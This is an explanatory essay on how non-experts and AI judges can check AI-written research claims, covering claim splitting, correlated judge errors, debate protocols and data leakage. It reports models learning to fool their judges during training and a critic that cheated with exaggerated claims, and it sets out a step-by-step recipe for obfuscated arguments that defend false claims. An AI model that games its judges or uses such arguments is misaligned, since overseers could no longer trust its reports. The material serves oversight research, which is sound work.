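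It is also unclear how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and eventually into claims like "California exists". Counts of the claims in a paper therefore vary. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) counts 32 per paper, including only sentences that make a contestable assertion about a scientific entity. An earlier project that annotated full papers marked 205.

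*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) draws on the AIDA framework, a common set of rules under which a scientific claim should be atomic, independent, declarative and absolute. These rules suit research audits badly because an "absolute" claim leaves out how certain it is and how it was found, which a reviewer of an experiment may need to know.

### What splitting does for a checker

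Ought returned to the subject in 2023, using language models instead of human participants. Its *Iterated Decomposition* described how to build programs that answer questions about scientific papers by making many small model calls, and how to fix the calls that fail. Its *Factored Verification* used a model to check summaries of academic papers claim by claim. Similar designs have since become common in automatic fact-checking, and other researchers have compared them with judging the whole text at once.

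Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran the most useful comparison. Their system splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each, uses a checker program to score each claim from 0 to 1, and combines the scores. They tested several splitting methods and checkers, and also gave each checker the unsplit text. The results below are for the method that split the text most finely. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

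| Texts | Checker | Average number of parts | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 3.9 | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 3.9 | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 8.7 | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak checker a little and hurt the strong ones. (A gentler method, with about five parts per answer, raised GPT-4o-mini to 67.3%.) Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, where the whole text has complexity kₒ and the average part has complexity k_d. Searching for evidence on the whole text goes wrong with probability e, while splitting the text and searching for every part goes wrong with a combined probability E. The gain from splitting is then

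A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(kₒ)(1 − e)

If e is 5% and E is 15%, a weak checker that gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts right gains 0.80 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.11, or eleven percentage points, from splitting. A strong checker that goes from 90% to 93% loses about six. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure e and E directly, but they found the pattern the formula predicts when they varied the length of the text. They scored results by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 when the checker judged it whole to 0.85 when they split it into nine parts. For nine sentences together, F1 rose from 0.62 when judged whole to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

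Bad splits caused much of the drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues examined texts that the checker had judged correctly when whole but wrongly when split, and found four kinds of mistake in the splits: missing context, ambiguous wording, needless fragmentation and changed meaning. Missing context includes lost logical relations. For example, a splitter may turn "the probe beat the baseline because it reads internal activity" into two true claims, one about the scores and one about the probe's input, and drop the "because". When the researchers had a model review and repair its own splits, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% on the unsplit text.

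Other results are similarly mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made models worse at verifying claims about numbers, mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues, which the models then pursued. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests that a single fixed splitting rule may work poorly when some texts are much denser with facts than others.

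Splitting a claim helps when one part is false and the rest is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, one of which gave the wrong direction for a change in the brain. If a model judges the whole claim at once, evidence for the other two parts can outweigh the contradiction. A model that checks each part separately can find the false one, which is enough to refute the whole claim.

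The gain from splitting a claim seems to depend on whether each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when every subclaim had matching evidence. When every subclaim instead had the same evidence, collected for the whole claim, splitting barely changed F1 on that dataset. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. This is a reason to make an AI research agent attach a specific file or log to every claim, as in the probe example, instead of giving each judge the whole project folder.

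These studies are mildly encouraging if laypeople resemble weak checkers, because weak checkers gained the most from splitting. But on the Wikipedia claims, splitting improved AlignScore by only two points, while MiniCheck without splitting scored 25 points higher than AlignScore. The comparison with people is also loose, because a layperson's ability varies by task. Someone may be excellent at comparing two numbers but unable to read code.

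### Sorting claims by what a judge has to do

The claims in a machine-learning paper differ mainly in what a judge must do to check them: match a number to a record, rerun code, read a short piece of code, or decide whether something was adequate. The claims in the probe example divide as follows.

| What the judge does | Claims in the probe example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Match a number to a record | 4,000 labelled answers; baseline scored 88%; means over five seeds | The record, and simple arithmetic |
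| Rerun code | Accuracy measured on the remaining part | A working copy of the code and data, and a rule for how close is close enough |
| Read a short piece of code | Random 80/20 split; training only on the larger part | Some programming |
| Assess adequacy | The step from the six claims to "the probe detects deceptive answers" | Experience of similar experiments |

The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp. Anyone can count the 4,000 rows, but not everyone can judge whether the labels are right. "The baseline was fairly tuned" would belong in the table's bottom row, but the agent never made that claim, so the judge of the top step has to think of it.

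*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on how difficulty varies between these kinds of claims. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree of requirements that ends in pass/fail criteria, about 416 per paper and 8,316 in total. The researchers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could judge each criterion in under fifteen minutes. The final score is a weighted average, so one failed criterion lowers it only slightly, unlike under Ought's weakest-link rule.

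Experts needed tens of hours to grade one replication, so Starace and colleagues built an automated judge and compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. Their preferred judge, OpenAI's o3-mini model, reached an F1 of 0.83 overall and cost about $66 per paper. It scored 0.94 on whether results matched the paper, 0.82 on whether a given experiment had run, and 0.72 on whether code implemented a requirement correctly. Random guessing scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on each kind. All five models they tested did best at matching results. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the order of difficulty seems likely to be the same for people, and the gap between checking results and checking code is probably much wider for someone who cannot program.

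PaperBench differs from factored evaluation in two ways. Its judge had the full paper, related criteria and the relevant files, so it was not making local checks. The judge also assessed only whether an agent had reproduced what the paper describes, so an agent that faithfully copied a badly designed experiment could get full marks.

Matching numbers suits non-experts, though it is harder than it sounds. Ho and colleagues had graduate students and AI researchers judge 80 of their pairs, some with tables or figures that annotators had altered so that the claim no longer held. The participants' F1 scores averaged 0.88 for tables and 0.90 for figures, and two people looking at the same table agreed 87% of the time. These are good results, but the participants were trained and already had the right table or figure in front of them.

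The checker also needs access to the records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. They found that 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer inside a laboratory may have access to more, but an outside auditor often could not do even the easiest checks.

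A non-expert can judge the result of rerunning code if a technician or a program does the rerunning. PaperBench runs each agent's files on a fresh machine before grading, which helps separate real results from numbers that the agent simply wrote into a file. Two runs rarely give exactly the same number, so someone with experience has to decide in advance whether 95.4% confirms a reported 96%. The computing required is the more serious limit. A probe may train in minutes, but nobody will repeat a large model's training run to check one claim.

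Non-experts start to need real help when they have to read code. One PaperBench criterion requires a program to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A judge who knows basic programming can confirm that a line of code does this, but may not notice that code matching this description can still be slightly wrong. A rescaled reward of exactly 1 comes out as 32, which is a thirty-third bin if the program counts from zero.

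It is often better to turn a question about code into an experiment than to have an AI assistant translate the code into plain English, because the judge would then be checking the translation instead of the code. To test whether the probe's training script reads only the larger part of the data, someone can move the other 800 answers to a different machine and run the script with the original seed. The judge only has to compare the new weights file with the original. If the script finishes and the files match, that run did not need the missing answers.

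Non-experts have the most trouble judging whether a result is good enough. Ho and colleagues needed a separate label, "subjectively supported", for claims with words like "competitive" or "large margin", because their annotators couldn't tell whether those words were accurate. Expertise alone doesn't settle such cases. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts compared claims from Reddit with abstracts of clinical trials, and still agreed poorly after the researchers clarified the label definitions. The researchers then removed claims that a trial could not verify, and told the experts which patients, treatment and outcome to consider. The pilot rounds had only five or ten claims each, but they suggest that some disagreements come from the question rather than from the person answering.

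Simpler checks can replace part of an adequacy judgment. Tuning a method means trying different settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, and keeping the best. A non-expert can check whether the agent tried as many settings for the baseline as for the probe, and whether the baseline's best setting was at the edge of the range tried, in which case a better one may lie outside it. An expert has to think of these checks only once and can then reuse them for hundreds of reports. The checks do not establish that the baseline was the right one to use.

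Writing good checks takes a lot of expertise, however. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks and the help of one of the original paper's authors. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics well, and the models of the time could not do it reliably. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but for a single AI-written report that an expert could read in an afternoon, it would take more expert time than it saved.

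### When the expert has no short argument

An experienced researcher might consider the baseline's 88% suspiciously low because they have trained many classifiers of this type and would have expected about 92%. This belief may be well justified, but the researcher cannot give a layperson a short argument for it, because the justification is years of examples that the layperson hasn't seen.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this expert-concept problem as a general obstacle to checking expert work in small steps. People and models know some things by reasoning step by step and others by generalising from data. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts use concepts that compress long arguments, and they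 often trust these concepts because of experience rather than a proof from simpler principles. For instance, the probe is "overfitted" if it has learned accidents of its training examples instead of a general pattern. The definition is short, but recognising overfitting from a set of scores takes practice.

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem in their own experiments, in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Their write-up shows parts of two honest arguments as trees, each with around 30 claims even though less than half the tree was filled in. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides sometimes differed only over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Ought's film judges disagreed about single steps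 by far more than a few percentage points.

These debates involved a real gap in skill, although the subject was physics and not machine learning. Ho and colleagues tested students and researchers in the field, and experts supplied the human grades for PaperBench. Neither study shows how well an intelligent outsider would judge claims about machine-learning research, with or without an AI assistant.

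Sometimes a test can replace the missing argument. The researcher who distrusts the 88% can ask for another fifty settings of the baseline without explaining why. If the score rises to 92%, any judge can see that the original comparison was unfair. This works only for doubts that a small experiment can settle. If the researcher worries that the 4,000 answers look nothing like the deception a safety team should fear, there may be no such experiment. The team then has to decide how far to trust the researcher, and the best evidence may be how often the researcher's earlier suspicions were right.

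## Accumulating mistakes and flaws nobody can locate

A report can be hard to check even if non-experts judge each of its claims well, because small chances of error add up. If a result needs forty claims to be true, and each is independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all forty are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If the claims aren't independent, that chance can be as high as 98% when they tend to be true or false together, or 20% when no two are ever false at once.

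Reviewers also have to find the false claim. They can check every claim in a small tree, but a large project may have thousands of claims, and sometimes neither the author nor the critics know which one is wrong.

### How judges' errors add up

Suppose each judge is wrong about 20% of steps, whether sound or flawed, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. With one judge per step under the weakest-link rule, a sound forty-step result passes with probability 0.8⁴⁰, about one time in 7,500. With five judges per step and a majority vote, the group is wrong about a step with probability

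10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are wrong. Even so, a sound forty-step result passes only about 9% of the time (0.942⁴⁰).

A reviewer can reduce false alarms by requiring more objections before a step fails, but then more flawed results get through:

| A step fails if | Sound forty-step result passes | Same result with one flawed step passes |
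|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 judges object | 9% | 0.6% |
| at least 4 of 5 judges object | 76% | 20% |
| all 5 judges object | 99% | 66% |

More judges improve both columns. With seventeen judges per step and a majority vote, a sound result passes 90% of the time and a result with one flawed step passes about 0.2% of the time. However, this requires 680 judgments.

Rechecking only the rejected steps takes less work. With a majority vote, five judges wrongly reject an average of 2.3 steps in a sound result, and a more careful reviewer could look at those instead of all forty. If one step is flawed, the judges reject about three steps on average, and the flawed one is among them 94% of the time. The 9% figure is therefore a good reason not to treat every rejection as final, but a weak argument against small checks.

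### Judges who make the same mistakes

Voting removes only the mistakes that judges make independently. If 1% of sound steps look wrong to everyone, a sound forty-step result passes at most 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), however many people vote. If a tenth of flawed steps look right to everyone, voting won't catch that tenth. For example, many people think a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level is 95% likely to be true, and asking five of them instead of one doesn't help. Ought's film judges also tended to err towards believing what they read.

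A laboratory might prefer AI judges, which are cheap enough to check every step several times. But their mistakes overlap a lot. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two judges. If the judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have correlation c, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

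p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, 8% will get past both.

The study tested 15 models on five sets of true-or-false claims. Even after correcting for the models' habit of answering yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false in some pairs. Pairing models from different families (different developers' series) helped very little. When the researchers used probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this rate rose slightly.

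Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The method misses a model that accepts the false sentence and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. A reviewer could presumably try the same with human judges by sending some of them the opposite of the claim in the report.

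Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel on a task rather like judging a step: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

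The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases instead of the expected 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

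Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth about four to six independent judges. The comparison favours people because people also supplied the correct answers, but human judges may still have some advantage.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

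Correlations between pairs of models can also make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that estimates based on pairs understated how often every model failed together on open-ended problems by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested were wrong on six of 46 graduate-level science questions, and the wrong answers that models shared were often confident.

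In AI-run research, the judge may also be the same model as the agent that did the work. If the agent makes an honest mistake, the judge would probably have made it too. Gorbett and colleagues tested only fixed claims that neither model had written, but they suspect the models' errors are more alike when one checks the other's work.

### Searching a large tree

Suppose a tree has 1,000 steps and one is flawed. A reviewer who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. If 100 of the steps were flawed, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

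Checking everything is sometimes feasible. For example, an expert could check all the PaperBench criteria for one paper in at most about 100 hours, and an AI judge can do it far more cheaply. But a tree can be far larger if it covers a whole codebase or thousands of training runs, or if it has to spell out what an expert knows from experience.

Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, is an attempt to avoid this search. One AI system breaks a claim into parts, and another disputes one of them. They repeat this on the disputed part until they reach a step small enough for a human to judge. If each round halves the disputed portion of a 1,000-step argument, ten rounds reach a single step.

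Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a large change to a program. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The critic objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the program uses a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version number without reading any of the program.

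The critic in this example knows where the bug is. The original mathematical argument for debate ensured this by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, and an author can exploit that limit.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In their debates between people, Barnes and Christiano closed several loopholes. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the organisers could save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued. Barnes and Christiano also let debaters dispute whether the steps supported the conclusion. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can say which step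 is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that such a number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says that it does, because the test shows this, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

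- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly all of them contain no factor, so a judge who examines one will almost certainly find the claim about it true. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that "some step must be wrong, but I can't tell which". The judge sees two long arguments in which every step checked so far has been correct.

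Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof about the test would be easy to find, unlike a factor. Their physics debates, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every problem they were studying, and nobody could find the flaw without examining every step.

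After ordinary online workers did poorly as judges, the organisers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. But they had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the hidden errors, so it is hard to say how well the arguments would withstand expert scrutiny.

The recipe for such an argument is short:

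1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should be something an honest debater might say, and substantial enough to support your answer even if it is false.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend both of those claims in the same way, and keep going.

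A version in formal logic shows why this works. Someone defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then assert "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, since A can't imply something false if A is true. To defend A, they can choose another such statement B and assert "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. "A implies F" can be split in the same way. Each level doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false, so ten levels produce 1,024 claims with a single error whose location depends on unanswered questions.

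Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can still trust an argument if it is small enough for them to search for a flaw, or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

An honest AI agent can also create this problem by writing a long program with a bug it doesn't know about. Such a program is like an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate, and nobody may even suspect that the flaw exists. Unlike in the physics debates, though, reviewers of research can run experiments. If a score looks too good, they can replace half of the agent's program with trusted code, see whether the score falls, and then repeat the test within the faulty half. This finds the bad part in a few reruns, provided that the flaw has a visible symptom and the runs take little compute.

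### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. (An early version had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition. The revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects it.) A prover defends the claim, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. It goes roughly like this:

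1. The prover says whether the root claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false in combination.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one the estimator gave before, and the prover named the right direction, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them.
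5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with it.
6. At the end, a human judges the last subclaim, and the prover scores if the estimator's probability for it was off in the direction the prover named.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still reject the conclusion because one of them is false. The prover has to pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same strategy again, the error shrinks to about one point, and then to a tenth of a point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

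The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. The protocol therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's verdict is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

In a chain of forty claims that must all be true, ρ is 40. With a 2% chance of error per claim, the conclusion can fail up to 80% of the time, the worst case from the start of this section. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a case where two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A 2% chance of error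 per study can then overturn the conclusion at most 8% of the time.

The theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument who knows the answer to every subclaim can secure a certain minimum reward against any estimator. It also guarantees that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator, with computing power not too far above the prover's, that keeps the prover's average reward low. This second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so instability leads to false alarms rather than false passes.

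These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. With q subclaims per split, the bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

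One objection is that the protocol doesn't solve the problem from 2020, which was to tell long, delicate arguments that are true from obfuscated ones that look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol can't distinguish them and rejects both, and they prefer to err on the side of safety. They reply that the prover needs only one stable argument, which training would reward it for finding, and that people should distrust a delicate argument anyway if every step depends on imprecise human judgment. This reply seems fair for claims that have a stable argument, including some whose arguments are much too long to read, but it is an open question how many claims have one.

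A simpler protocol has since replaced the probabilities with a right to object. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic either picks a subclaim to pursue or shows that the author's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the author loses. In the paper's example, an AI agent doing social-science research defends a statistical assumption by saying that most papers in the field support it. Suppose the agent cites two-thirds of the papers as support. If most papers don't in fact support the assumption, at least a quarter of those cited don't either, so a critic who checks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the false claim. If the agent instead cites 50 of 99 papers, a single bad one could reverse the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

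Three levels of such two-thirds majorities, each over 99 items, give a tree with 970,299 claims at the bottom. A critic who picks at random on each level has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of finding a false claim on each attempt, so about 300 attempts give a 99% chance. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only to get verdicts. For a chain in which every claim must be true, ρ is the number of claims, so the critic has to search the whole tree.

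### Experiments with debate

Only one of the experiments here trained models on prover-estimator debate itself. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small language models debate reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger model as the final judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. They also say the failure is not just a matter of scale, which is hard to establish from models of one to eight billion weights and very shallow trees. They didn't test any obfuscated arguments, so the experiment mostly shows that the protocol isn't easy to train.

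A simpler form of debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes training a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge alone decided the reward, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions rose briefly and then fell because the model had learned to fool the judge. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution prevented the fall and closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's scores alone and training on the true answers.

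The opponent also cheated, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in a post of the same title. It wrote in bold and capitals and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They had to limit the length of its criticisms, because otherwise it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. In every setup they tried, the model without an opponent also learned to fool the judge. The 20% error rate assumed earlier for factored evaluation is therefore too optimistic once an agent has trained against its judges, because the agent will learn to produce the steps those judges get wrong.

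People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a short debate between two AI systems, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and to 65.3% in a different setup that combined several people's answers by a weighted vote. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side. Debate had little or mixed effect on most AI judges, and larger panels of them were not significantly better.

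A judge who picks the right one of two options 57.6% of the time does barely better than chance, and is far too unreliable to check a forty-step result. But the participants had only the debaters' words to go on, with no records or code to consult, and each debater had just three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about finding a hidden step.

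*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that AI judges assessing code, logic and mathematics did as well with just the solution and the critic's opening statement as with further rebuttals. This suggests that much of the debate may be unnecessary. If that holds for people, a reviewer could get most of the benefit from one critic's best objection to each step.

### Chains and independent support

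Under the theory, much depends on whether a machine-learning result is more like a chain or a majority vote. Most are probably a mixture. In the invented probe example, the result would fail if the probe had trained on the test answers, the scoring script had used the wrong file, or the baseline's score were wrong by several points. It would still hold if the dataset had 3,990 answers instead of 4,000, or if the agent had run four seeds instead of five.

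The five seeds are independent checks on some errors but not others. If one run crashed and reported a meaningless score, the other four would expose it. But all five use the same labels, scripts and baseline, so a mistake in any of these affects every run. Similarly, if a paper reports gains on nine datasets with one evaluation program, a mistake in that program can do much more harm than one bad dataset, because it can invalidate all nine results.

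A chain is less of a problem when its steps can be checked almost perfectly. If each of forty steps has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion fails at most 4% of the time. Reruns and file comparisons may come close to this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for mathematics, where a computer could check the precise parts of an argument and debate would be used for the rest. A reviewer of an experiment could check all of the shared data and scripts but only a sample of the repeated runs.

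The hard cases are results that depend on a series of judgment calls. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest. That conclusion might require that the test questions measure honesty, that they resemble real use, that nothing else explains the improvement, that the effect lasts, and that the comparison model was a fair one. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Adding judges can't raise that number, because the doubt comes from the evidence rather than from how carefully people read it.

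A separate line of evidence would help, such as a second study with different questions and a different program. With AI agents, this now takes much less work. But two agents built on the same model may well choose the same flawed questions or write the same bug, so a reviewer should count the second study as independent only if its data, code and methods really differ from the first.

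## Errors that arise between correct steps

Checking each step separately finds an error only if it lies within a single step. In the invented probe report, all seven steps are correct on their own, but the result is wrong because of how two of them combine.

An error that arises between correct steps is an interaction flaw. One way to define it exactly is by how much a judge must see to find it. Suppose the judge knows everything about the field but sees only the steps they are given, each with its evidence. Let k be the smallest number of steps the judge must see together to show that the result is unsound.

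- If k is 1, a step is false or badly supported, and a local check can catch it. The wrong line of code that outlasted 41 players in Ought's relay was a flaw of this sort.
- If k is 2 or more, the result has an interaction flaw. Each step is correct when read alone.
- If even the whole tree is not enough, something is missing from it, such as a failed run that the agent never recorded. The judge may suspect a gap but can't show from the tree that it matters.

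By this definition, the tree about the banned Chinese film had a faulty step, not an interaction flaw, because the judge of its top step could see the gap.

### The leak in the probe example

The agent's 4,000 answers come from only 400 prompts. The agent gave the language model each prompt in ten wordings and kept all ten answers, which is an easy and reasonable way to get more data. It then split the 4,000 answers at random.

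Each answer in the test part therefore has nine close relatives, the answers to the other wordings of the same prompt. Each relative had an 80% chance of landing in the training part. The chance that none of the nine did is about

0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

or one in two million. So practically all of the 800 test answers have a near-copy in the training data, and the average one has about seven.

Suppose the language model lies about the same subjects regardless of the question's wording. The ten answers to a prompt will then usually share a label, so the probe can recognise the subject from the model's internal activity and repeat the label it learned for that subject. It will score well on these 800 answers without having learned anything about deception, and it may do no better than guessing on a new subject. This is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training or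 selection of a model and inflates its score.

Both claims are true. The judge of "The dataset contains 4,000 labelled answers" opens the file, counts 4,000 rows and passes the claim, and there is nothing wrong with a dataset that contains paraphrases. The judge of the second claim reads a few lines of code that split the data at random, as the agent says and as most textbooks recommend. The judge of the top step sees both claims but not the data file, so they can't know about the paraphrases. The five seeds don't help, because any random split of these answers has the same problem.

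The agent could have avoided the leak by splitting the prompts instead of the answers, with 320 prompts for training and 80 for testing. The training and test sets would still hold 3,200 and 800 answers, so every number in the report except the scores would stay the same.

The 96% comes from an invented example, so it is impossible to say how far it would fall, but there is a close parallel in medicine. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues tested a method for diagnosing the disease from brain scans twice on the same dataset. Accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test data, but 66% when they kept each person's slices together. The models had apparently learned to recognise individual patients, for example by scanner noise or head position.

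Near-copies can also inflate scores in computer security. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) tests models that search program code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. It scores them with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. The worst-affected model scored 0.89 on the original data, 0.77 with exact duplicates removed, and 0.65 with similar samples removed as well. A reviewer who asked only for exact duplicates to be removed would have seen half of the total drop.

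### Choosing predictors too early

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. The average of the five scores estimates how well the method would do on new data.

A standard statistics textbook shows how this can go wrong. In its simulation there are 50 samples, half in one class and half in the other, and 5,000 predictors for each sample. The predictors are random numbers that have nothing to do with the classes, so on new samples every classifier is wrong half the time. The analysis goes as follows:

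1. Find the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 samples.
2. Build a classifier from these 100, which gives a new sample the label of the training sample it most resembles.
3. Estimate the classifier's error by cross-validation.

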